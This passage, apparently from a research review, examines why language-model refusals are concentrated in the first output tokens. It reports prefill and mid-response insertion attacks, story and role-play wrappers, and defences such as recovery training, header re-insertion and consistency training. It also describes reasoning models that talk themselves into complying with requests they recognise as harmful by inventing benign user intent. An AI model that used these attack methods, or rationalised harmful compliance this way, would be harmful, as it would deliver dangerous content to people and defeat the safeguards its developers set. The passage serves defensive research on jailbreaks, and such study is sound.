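| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement against prefills is unsurprising because the training closely resembled the attack. The other results are better evidence that token depth matters, since the training included neither suffixes nor unusual sampling settings. But GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

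The other remedy protects the opening tokens when someone trains the model further. It multiplies each token's training signal by

w = 2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the log of the token's probability under the original aligned model minus the log of its probability under the model in training. At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. If training makes a token ten times as likely, Δ is about −2.3. With β = 2, the weight then falls to 0.02 and the token's probability almost stops rising. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

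Llama 2 then gave harmful responses to only 4.6% of test requests after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% under standard training. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models still learned most of what they needed from ordinary datasets, though Llama 2's accuracy on maths problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under standard training.

Tightly constraining just five tokens thus preserved nearly all the models' safe behaviour, which is strong evidence that this behaviour depended on those tokens. However, the constraint makes shallow alignment harder to remove without making it deeper. It also works only if whoever runs the training, such as a company that lets customers train its models through an online service, agrees to use it.

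### What a prefill leaves unchanged

In July 2026, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* examined what happens inside a model during a prefill attack. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests in plain form, but only 3 when its response had to begin with three agreeable words. Three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters refused at most 5% under this attack. Larger models resisted a little better. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Of 48 non-refusals checked from the smallest Qwen model, 45 contained harmful content, so the model had not just changed the subject.

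A probe at the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to harmful requests that the model answered under the prefill attack, 0.966 to harmful requests without the prefill, and 0.055 to harmless requests. The attack could not have changed the score, because the prefill comes after the whole prompt and later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states. The 0.975 is therefore not evidence that the model's recognition of harm survived the attack.

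The high score shows that the model represented the requests as harmful, so missing refusal knowledge cannot explain its answers. It does not show how the attack works, or whether the same holds for role-play, rewriting or encoding, which change the prompt and could also change the harm signal.

A weaker opening gave a more informative result. With it, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and did not refuse the other 29. In pairs of one request from each group, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Requests with a stronger harm signal were therefore somewhat more likely to be refused when the opening did not settle the outcome. With only 70 requests, this relationship is uncertain and may partly reflect other differences between the requests.

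### Restoring refusal early in the response

The study then tested where in the response a change could bring refusal back. It added the harm direction to the model's hidden states over different parts of a window spanning the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where the direction was present | Refusal rate under attack |
|---|---:|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
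| A single token at the onset | 9% |

Adding the direction to the early part of the response was therefore enough to restore refusals, but it had to cover more than one token and include the prefill. Adding it only to the tokens that the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals.

Some of this effect came from disturbing the model rather than from what the direction represents. In a larger comparison, the harm direction raised refusals to 48%, while random directions of the same size raised them to 14% on average. The random results ranged from 0% to 60%, so a single random direction would have been a poor control. On new requests, the refusal rates were 42% for the harm direction and 13% for random ones.

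Replacing the state at the start of the response with an average state from harmful prompts restored every refusal. In another control, an average state from harmless prompts did the same, so the effect was not specific to harmful prompts. Either replacement interrupted the answer, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

A more effective intervention used the difference between the model's average state early in a normal refusal and its average state under attack, calculated from 260 requests. Adding this difference to the first half of the response raised refusals on 100 new requests from about zero to 74%. In the controls, a random change of the same size had no effect, and adding the difference raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The state early in the response therefore strongly influences whether the model refuses, and much of that influence lies outside the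 single harm direction.

### Ordinary text continuation

A prefill might work by suppressing a refusal mechanism, or simply because language models continue whatever text they are given. To distinguish these explanations, the study blocked attention from the early response tokens to the prefill, so the model could no longer draw on it directly. As a control, it blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt.

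| Model | Outcome | No blocking | Prefill blocked | Control |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | Refusal | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | Harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Harmful content also fell sharply in the base models. These models had no safety training, so the prefill had no trained refusal to suppress, and its effect must come largely from ordinary text continuation. Blocking attention late in the response made almost no difference, which fits the earlier tests.

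Safety training still had some effect, though it was weak compared with that of the preceding text. When blocking made the harmful continuation less likely, the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as its base model did. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking did not clearly bring refusals back, so this part of the result may not extend to larger models.

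### Bringing refusal back in the middle of a response

If the preceding text keeps a harmful answer going, a marker that normally starts a new response might interrupt it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tests this with the assistant header, which marks the start of the model's turn in the chat template. At regular intervals, the method copies the unfinished response, adds the header and has the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation is a refusal, the method stops the original response.

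The researchers tested this with prefills taken from long harmful answers by a GPT model they had trained to comply. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused, or a detector stopped it, after a 500-token prefill.

| Defence | AdvBench requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training, as in Qi and colleagues | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Header inserted again | 90.8% | 79.2% |
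| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% of the time with the header, even after 500 tokens. The method does not change the model's parameters, so the model must still have been able to refuse well into the harmful answer.

The header did not make the models refuse everything. Gemma refused none of the problems in four standard tests of maths, programming and general reasoning. It refused 6.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a harder test.

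Zhang and colleagues also studied how easily a probe could separate harmful from harmless conversations as the responses got longer. Before the response began, the hidden states of the two groups overlapped. At headers inserted later, the groups became steadily easier to separate, and probes reached an accuracy above 99.5%. At the last token of the response itself, the groups became harder to separate.

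The researchers conclude that models have an innate sense of harm which the header unlocks. A more cautious reading is that the model can judge the conversation as harmful when the header gives it a new starting point. By then, the hidden states can draw on both the request and hundreds of tokens of harmful answer, so a strong signal late in the response does not show that the model recognised the harm in the original prompt. The model may also form this judgement only at the header, without having represented it clearly while writing the answer.

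The harm signals that Chua and colleagues found in responses to rewritten requests are ambiguous in the same way. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, Zhang and colleagues' probe detected nearly all the harmful answers, but inserting the header was less effective at bringing back refusals, so even a clear late signal of harm may not be enough to make a model refuse.

### Why training might concentrate on the opening

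Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of shallow alignment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start by observing that a base model can usually complete a refusal once it has the opening words, so training has little to correct in the later tokens.

The network produces a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When a training step makes a token with probability p more likely, it pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is therefore 95 times as large for an unexpected refusal word with a probability of 0.05 as for a later word with a probability of 0.99.

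The theorem assumes *autoregressive consistency*. For any small number ε, there must be a position in the response after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. This must hold for both refusals and harmful answers. The main step shows that the softmax probabilities then barely respond to changes in the scores. If C is the maximum rate at which the scores can change with the model's parameters, the probabilities at late positions can change at a rate of at most

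C√(2ε).

With ε = 0.005, this is 0.1C. The first training update therefore has little effect on late positions, so the tokens there remain predictable and the next update also has little effect. Lyu and colleagues extend this argument to many updates, both for training on example refusals and for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also assume that the relevant gradients stay bounded and that the updates are small enough for the number of training steps.

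Real models fall well short of the argument's main assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is no restriction. Lyu and colleagues present these measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, since natural language usually allows several good continuations. That version may well be right, but the theorem does not prove it. The condition on update size also limits how far training can move the model in total, which makes small late changes less surprising.

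Their experiments also reveal another gap in the theory. They had models begin with part of a refusal, then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully more than 75% of the time, so a refusal at the start is not enough to protect the rest of the response. But returning to the refusal would also have been consistent with the text so far, and often with more of it. The theory would need to explain why recent words outweigh earlier ones.

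Lyu and colleagues also compared three kinds of further training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the share of harmful responses when the attacker supplied 25 or 100 harmful tokens.

| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
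| Recovery from harmful insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings only partly protected models against insertions. Training on insertions worked about as well as training on openings against long prefills, and much better against insertions. A model can therefore learn to recover from harmful text at the start of a response without becoming equally good at recovering from harmful text that appears later.

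Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had earlier proposed that later tokens receive a weaker training signal simply because of their position. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and influence more predictions than later tokens do. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later.

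To locate unfinished training, they counted *base-favoured tokens*, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful openings, they found about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. Making these tokens less likely during generation cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%.

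This defence is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, the base model will give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. These tokens do not show that training was incomplete. Bach and colleagues also took the counts from a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version. The argument about dependence also has a weakness. Attention connects distant tokens directly, so a later token's training signal does not have to pass back through every token before it.

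The two accounts differ on surprising words late in a response, which should give a strong training signal if predictability matters most and a weak one if position does. Qi and colleagues' recovery training is an indirect test, because its refusals came after as many as 100 tokens of harmful text, where a refusal is very unexpected. The model learned to produce them from only 256 requests. This favours predictability, although it does not rule out a smaller effect of position. It also suggests that shallow alignment comes partly from the choice of training examples and is not an unavoidable result of generating text one token at a time.

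### Three kinds of depth

Researchers describe safety training as shallow or deep in several senses, which need different tests.

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in output tokens | How far into a harmful answer the model can still refuse | Supply harmful openings of different lengths |
| Depth in layers | Which of the network's layers help produce a refusal, and how many | Change or remove the outputs of different layers |
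| Breadth across prompt forms | How many presentations of a request the model still refuses | Attack the same request in many ways |

A refusal can depend on the first few output tokens even when the computation behind it is spread across many layers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate on plain requests never fell. Removing all the attention heads in a middle layer also left the rate at 100%. However, three words at the start of the response were enough to defeat nearly every refusal.

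Resistance to long prefills does not guarantee resistance to other attacks either. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training, which refused about half of the requests even after a 500-token prefill. But AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt, succeeded 94% of the time on this version and 92% on the original model.

For the same reason, a gap between plain and attacked prompts does not prove that alignment is shallow in tokens. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of plain prompts and 60% of attacked ones. Given a plain prompt and the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the first model still refuses 85% of the time and the second only 5%. The two models have the same resilience gap, but the first model's alignment is much deeper in tokens. Under attack, the first model may be losing its refusals before the response begins, as the models in the role-play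 study seemed to.

To measure token depth, researchers need to keep the prompt fixed and vary the response. Harmful openings of different lengths work well for this, but refusal openings are much less useful because even a base model will usually continue one as a refusal. It also helps to measure the probability of refusal before the first output token, because if an attacked prompt has already made refusal unlikely, the failure began before the model wrote anything.

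### Models that assess a request before answering

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. When a model reasons first, more than one point in its output can determine whether it refuses, and its answer may begin hundreds of tokens in.

Training a model to use that reasoning for safety can work well. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent, keeping both their reasoning and their answers safe, and making the two agree. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of safe responses rose from 52.1% to 99.0% on plain StrongREJECT requests and from 48.6% to 100% under the rewriting attack PAIR. Before training, the two rates were only 3.5 points apart because the model already failed on nearly half of the plain requests. Much of the improvement may therefore have been in refusal knowledge. These scores do not measure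 whether the model could recover from a harmful opening.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at token positions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. Across five sets of attacks spread over several messages, the best versions raised average safe-response rates from 59.9% to 92.9% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 10.0% to 21.6% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

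They then measured the KL divergence between each model before and after this training, giving both versions the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the early positions, peaked near the point where the trained model normally writes its decision, and then faded. Ma and colleagues interpret this to mean that the training acts on the assessment and decision instead of on a refusal opening.

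The measurement is weaker evidence for that interpretation than it appears. To compare the models on identical text, the researchers used a direct answer from a model without the new instructions and turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning. That answer contained no assessment or decision, so the peak matches the decision's usual position only by token count and does not show what happens while a model assesses a request.

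Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", even the untrained versions replied safely every time, much as base models continue a refusal when given its opening words. When they forced it to be "comply", the untrained versions lost most of their safe behaviour but the trained ones remained far safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

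The researchers then forced a "refuse" decision and followed it with the beginning of a harmful reply. A few tokens of that reply removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short harmful openings well, and its safety fell gradually as they got longer, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. Every model eventually became less safe, so an explicit assessment did not remove the weakness to harmful text later in the response. Ma and colleagues did not design their method to stop this attack, because they assume an attacker who can send messages but cannot write part of the model's response.

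## Asking models whether they recognise the harm in a request

Researchers can test refusal knowledge verbally by asking a model whether a request is harmful. This requires no access to hidden states, so it also works on closed models. If the model classifies the request as harmful but answers it anyway, a failure to recognise the harm is unlikely to be the reason.

### How the question affects the result

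If a model judges whether a request is harmful just before answering it, the judgement becomes part of the text that the answer continues, which can make a refusal more likely. Some training methods use this effect by teaching models to state the user's intent first. If the model is asked for its judgement after answering, it may be judging its own answer as well as the request.

Asking in a separate conversation avoids both problems. But the reply-inversion test suggested that judging and refusing depend on partly different signals, so a model's correct judgement in one conversation may not guide its answer in another. Attacked prompts are harder to test this way because a role-play wrapper might influence the judgement as well as the answer, while quoting the whole prompt as text to assess might remove much of the wrapper's effect.

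In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated its harm, then responded to the same request in a new conversation. The 300 plain requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had two paraphrases. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% of the time | Refused 80–100% of the time |
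|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 98.9% |

In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse a request but then answered it. It could have recognised the harm in these requests but answered anyway. The errors could also be due to chance, since the models' predictions were least accurate for requests they refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split, with 45 unexpected answers and 55 unexpected refusals.

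Accurate predictions do not prove that a model has access to its internal states, because it could also predict well by knowing what chatbots usually refuse. Llama's results show why these tests need harmless requests too. It almost always predicted its behaviour correctly on requests it consistently refused, but it was wrong about nearly a third of those it consistently answered, mostly because it expected to refuse them.

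A model can also judge that a request is harmful without judging that it should refuse. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models identified a harm but still gave guidance that furthered it. The rate was 4% for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Many surveillance systems are legal, so a model may recognise that one threatens civil liberties without having learned to refuse requests to design it.

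### Three ways of making a model unsafe

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, asked models about harm and refusal separately. They changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers, and an edit that suppressed the refusal direction. All the altered models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness on plain harmful requests.

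The researchers then asked each model how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance an answer would contain. They calculated each rating from the model's probabilities for the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not affect it.

The models altered by reinforcement learning rated the requests much as the original models did. They judged the requests to be violations that a safe assistant should refuse, yet answered them. The fine-tuned models largely stopped making these judgements. Suppressing the refusal direction weakened the judgements somewhat in Qwen but hardly affected them in Llama. However, all the requests were harmful, so a model that rated everything as a violation would also have seemed to recognise harm.

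Kabir and Tiganj next told the models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse, and whether an answer would enable harm. The table gives average harmfulness scores on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

| Change to the weights | Qwen, direct | Qwen, with reflection | Llama, direct | Llama, with reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.70 |
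| Fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

They argue that reflection worked on the models altered by reinforcement learning because those models still recognised harm, and they call its effect on the fine-tuned models negligible. The Qwen results fit this account well. But the fine-tuned Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the Llama altered by reinforcement learning, and ended lower. The fine-tuned Llama responded to reflection at least as strongly as the other Llama, even though it had lost most of its explicit judgement and the other had kept it.

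Fine-tuning may have damaged Llama so badly that the longer prompt confused it. Its accuracy on a test of school maths problems had fallen from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a confused answer would probably get a low harmfulness score. The instruction also implies that refusing may be the right response, and a model could act on that cue without assessing the request. Giving the same instruction with harmless requests would help test both explanations.

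Other results support the distinction between the methods. When the researchers restored the original model's refusal direction, refusals recovered strongly in the models where they had suppressed it, partly in those trained with reinforcement learning, and hardly at all in the fine-tuned ones. However, they did not repeat the training with different seeds, and they used different settings for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so some of the differences may come from those choices.

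Reinforcement learning also made the models attempt requests they could not fulfil. When asked about things that do not exist, the altered Llama invented information 97.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the original. Further training to admit such limits cut the rate to 2.0%, but the model remained about as likely as before to give harmful answers. The altered models also predicted their own behaviour poorly. In the published examples, the unsafe versions of Qwen generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests.

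### Reasoning that overrides a stated concern

Models that reason before answering sometimes state whether a request is harmful without being asked. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as maths and programming. The original chat models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. Yet when asked whether each request was safe, the reasoning versions classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

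This test also lacked harmless requests, but the models' written reasoning is further evidence that they recognised the harm. Depending on the model, about 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning in which the model gave itself a reason to comply. For example, it might assume, with no basis in the request, that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal.

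A model can speculate about the user's intent without treating that speculation as a reason to comply. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in reasoning, labels such speculation separately from a charitable conclusion about intent that the model uses to justify complying.

Yong and Bach tested whether these arguments affected one model's internal states. They extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. In 102 cases, they took a sentence that argued for complying and had the model rewrite it, from the same preceding text, without the argument. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed neither score by more than 0.2. When the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm direction just after a sentence that argued for complying, the model refused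 more often.

In the role-play experiments, the signal of harm stayed strong even when the model answered the request. But here, the model seems to recognise the harm and then revise its assessment. Asking it separately whether the request is harmful could miss this change, because the model would be reasoning towards a verdict instead of an answer.

The perceived-harm direction may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe" or "unsafe", because the researchers extracted it from responses in which instructions had told the model which verdict to give. A lower score may also be reasonable if the model assumes the request came from a security professional, since some requests would then be less harmful. In that case, the model's mistake is making that assumption without evidence.

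These arguments do not always lead to an unsafe answer. When Yong and Bach retrained the model with some examples of safety reasoning, it refused most harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still came after reasoning in favour of complying.

### Producing harmful content and understanding it

A model might use the same parameters to produce harmful content and to understand why it is harmful. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by removing parameters and checking which abilities remained. They gave each parameter the score

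I = W × ∂L/∂W,

where W is the parameter's value and L is a loss that falls as a harmful answer becomes more probable. A negative score means that setting the parameter to zero should make the harmful answer less likely.

The researchers removed the parameters with the most negative scores, except those important for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about 0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The table shows the effect on two models.

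| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmfulness of responses (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The models almost completely lost the ability to produce harmful answers but kept most of their ability to judge and explain harm. This is good evidence that the two abilities are largely separable, though not fully independent, since Llama also began to call many harmless requests harmful. Training the altered models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived.

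To get these results, Orgad and colleagues had to supply the opening words of each response. Without those words, both altered models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions about harm. A researcher who counted those refusals as failed judgements would have wrongly concluded that the models could no longer recognise harm.

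A model that has lost its refusals may also be worse at judging whether requests are harmful, depending on how it lost them. When the researchers removed parameters that support refusal in Qwen, the share of harmful requests that the model judged harmful fell from 99% to 63% with one method and to 18% with another.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the parameters that Qwen used to judge harm. Qwen then answered "no" when asked whether harmful requests were harmful, but still refused 81% of such requests when they came without the question. It also still explained the harm well, scoring 4.5 out of 5, although the instruction to explain had already told it that the request was harmful. A wrong judgement therefore does not prove that a model lacks refusal knowledge. The experiment worked only in Qwen, because the researchers could not remove Llama's ability to judge harm without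 damaging the model in other ways.

### Refusal without stated recognition

Ordinary models may also refuse attacked prompts without showing that they recognise the harm. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with 40 short stories that contained harmful material, each with a request for literary analysis. On average, 71.3% of the responses were unsafe. When models did refuse, they usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal response, and rarely identified the harmful content. The researchers suggest that these refusals may come from cautious rules of thumb rather than recognition of the harm.

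*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) studied how models respond to harmful requests under pressure and recorded whether each answer explicitly acknowledged the harm. A model can recognise harm without mentioning it, and the paper did not treat acknowledgement as a measure of internal recognition. Its evidence on recognition is also limited because it gives no count of how often refusals named the harm. The tests used the providers' default safety settings, so filters may have produced some of the refusals.

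A high refusal rate under attack is not enough to establish refusal knowledge. Llama, for example, refused harmful and benign encoded requests equally often. For the stories, researchers could ask the model to identify any harmful passage, and also give it a similar story without one. If the model finds the harmful passage and analyses the harmless story normally, its refusals are much more likely to depend on recognising harm.

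A model that recognises the harm in a plain request may miss it when the same request is placed inside a story or code. Gondil, Kabir and Tiganj, Yong and Bach, and Orgad and colleagues all asked about plain requests, so their results cannot show whether models recognise the harm in attacked versions. Researchers need to ask about the attacked version and compare the model's judgement with its response for each prompt, because the totals can match even when judgements and responses disagree on individual prompts.

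## Training experiments that use plain and attacked pairs

Training can also provide evidence about what a model already knows. If a model refuses a plain request but answers the attacked version, researchers can train it to respond to the attacked version with its own refusal of the plain one. This method is called consistency training, and it uses no refusals written by people or other models. If the model then refuses attacked versions of other requests too, it probably already had the necessary refusals, and training extended them to more ways of presenting a request.

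This inference is weaker than it looks because researchers still choose the pairs. If every training pair contains a harmful request, the model might become more cautious in general, learn to refuse requests it used to answer, or learn to reject text that looks like a jailbreak.

To rule out new learning about harm, researchers would need to test the model on requests that the training could not have taught it to refuse. For example, they could train on attacked requests about fraud and test on attacked requests about weapons. They would also need to measure refusals of plain requests before and after training. If the model starts to refuse plain requests that it used to answer, training has added refusals instead of extending existing ones. As a control, researchers could also train a copy of the model on the same refusals paired with the plain requests, which would give it the same training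 in refusal without any attacks.

### Matching responses and matching hidden states

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of consistency training on four open Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The original model first responds to the plain prompt x, which gives a target response y. Training then makes y more likely after the attacked prompt x′ by reducing the loss

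L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens of y).

The first word of the refusal adds 3.0 to the loss if its probability after the attacked prompt is 0.05, but only 0.1 if its probability is 0.9.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the hidden states and uses no responses. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h(x′) is the state of the model in training on the attacked prompt and h₀(x) is the original model's state on the plain one. Matching the states at every token made training unstable, so the researchers used only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If an attack adds text after the request, these may be little more than the template's closing markers.

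For training data, they attacked HarmBench requests in several ways and kept only the refusal reversals, the pairs in which the model refused the plain prompt and answered the attacked one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training, on the same pairs. DPO makes the model's response to the plain prompt more likely and its response to the attacked prompt less likely.

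The table shows results for two models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The harmful prompts are attacked versions of requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak and resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% (68.5–74.0) | 93.3% (87.5–97.1) |
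| Gemma 2 27B | BCT | 3.5% (2.4–4.6) | 90.5% (84.8–95.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | ACT | 13.5% (11.4–15.5) | 95.2% (90.5–99.0) |
| Gemma 2 27B | DPO | 1.8% (1.0–2.6) | 88.5% (81.7–94.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% (65.0–70.6) | 98.1% (95.2–100) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% (2.0–3.9) | 73.1% (64.4–81.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% (49.3–55.2) | 95.2% (90.4–99.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5% (2.4–4.6) | 63.8% (54.3–72.4) |

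BCT's results are more impressive for Gemma 2 27B than for Gemini. In Gemma, BCT cut attack success by 68 points, while answers to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell by less than 3 points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore cannot be explained by the model refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. In Gemini, BCT reduced answers to these harmless prompts by 25 points, so part of its improvement probably came from reacting to the form of the prompt. It is unclear how much, because the harmless prompts did not use the same wrappers as the harmful ones.

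BCT was not clearly a better defence than DPO. Gemma 3 27B had an attack success rate of 5.6% after DPO and 11.0% after BCT, but it answered more of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts after BCT (89.4% against 76.2%). The refusals used for training also did not have to be in the model's own words. Gemma 3 4B had an attack success rate of 33.7% after BCT but only 3.9% after training on refusals from the previous generation of Gemma. The main evidence for existing refusal knowledge is therefore the choice of pairs, since the model had refused every training request in plain form.

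The study does not report how often the models refused the plain versions of the test requests, so readers can't tell how far training restored refusals that the attacks had reversed and how far it produced new ones. The confidence intervals for attack success are also too narrow, because the study treats about six attacked versions of each of ClearHarm's 179 requests as independent. If results for the same request had a correlation of 0.3, the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide, which would not change the main result.

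BCT and ACT seem to change models in different ways. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, BCT moved the hidden states for the plain and altered prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one without processing the two prompts alike. If the same is true of jailbreaks, BCT may create a new mechanism for refusal instead of repairing the one that the attack disrupted.

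Training may also have reduced Gemini's general ability. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 85.4% after BCT on jailbreaks, compared with 90.3% for the original model in the sycophancy experiments. The two Gemma 3 models did as well as before or slightly better.

### Training on the model's current responses

BCT uses target responses that stay the same throughout training, and a model may learn their surface features. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write new responses to the attacked prompts at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then read the plain prompt and calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. Training reduces the average of

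δₜ = ln p(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − ln p₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where p is the probability from the model in training and p₀ is the probability from the original model. Suppose the model in training begins with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.6, while the original model gives that word only 0.01 after the plain prompt. Then δ is ln 60, or 4.1, and training makes the word less likely. For a word of refusal with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, δ is −2.2, and training makes it more likely.

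The researchers trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with attacked versions, and tested them on 100 other requests. The fixed attacks in both sets were role-plays and invented scenarios, mostly from PAIR. They also trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and then allowed it up to 40 attempts on each of 83 other test requests. The table gives attack success rates with 95% confidence intervals. OPCT stands for on-policy consistency training.

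| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% (23.3–41.4) | 95% (88.3–98.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 16.9% (10.3–26.3) |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% (28.8–47.6) | 100% (95.6–100) |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1% (1.6–10.0) | 12.0% (6.7–20.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1.2% (0.2–6.5) |
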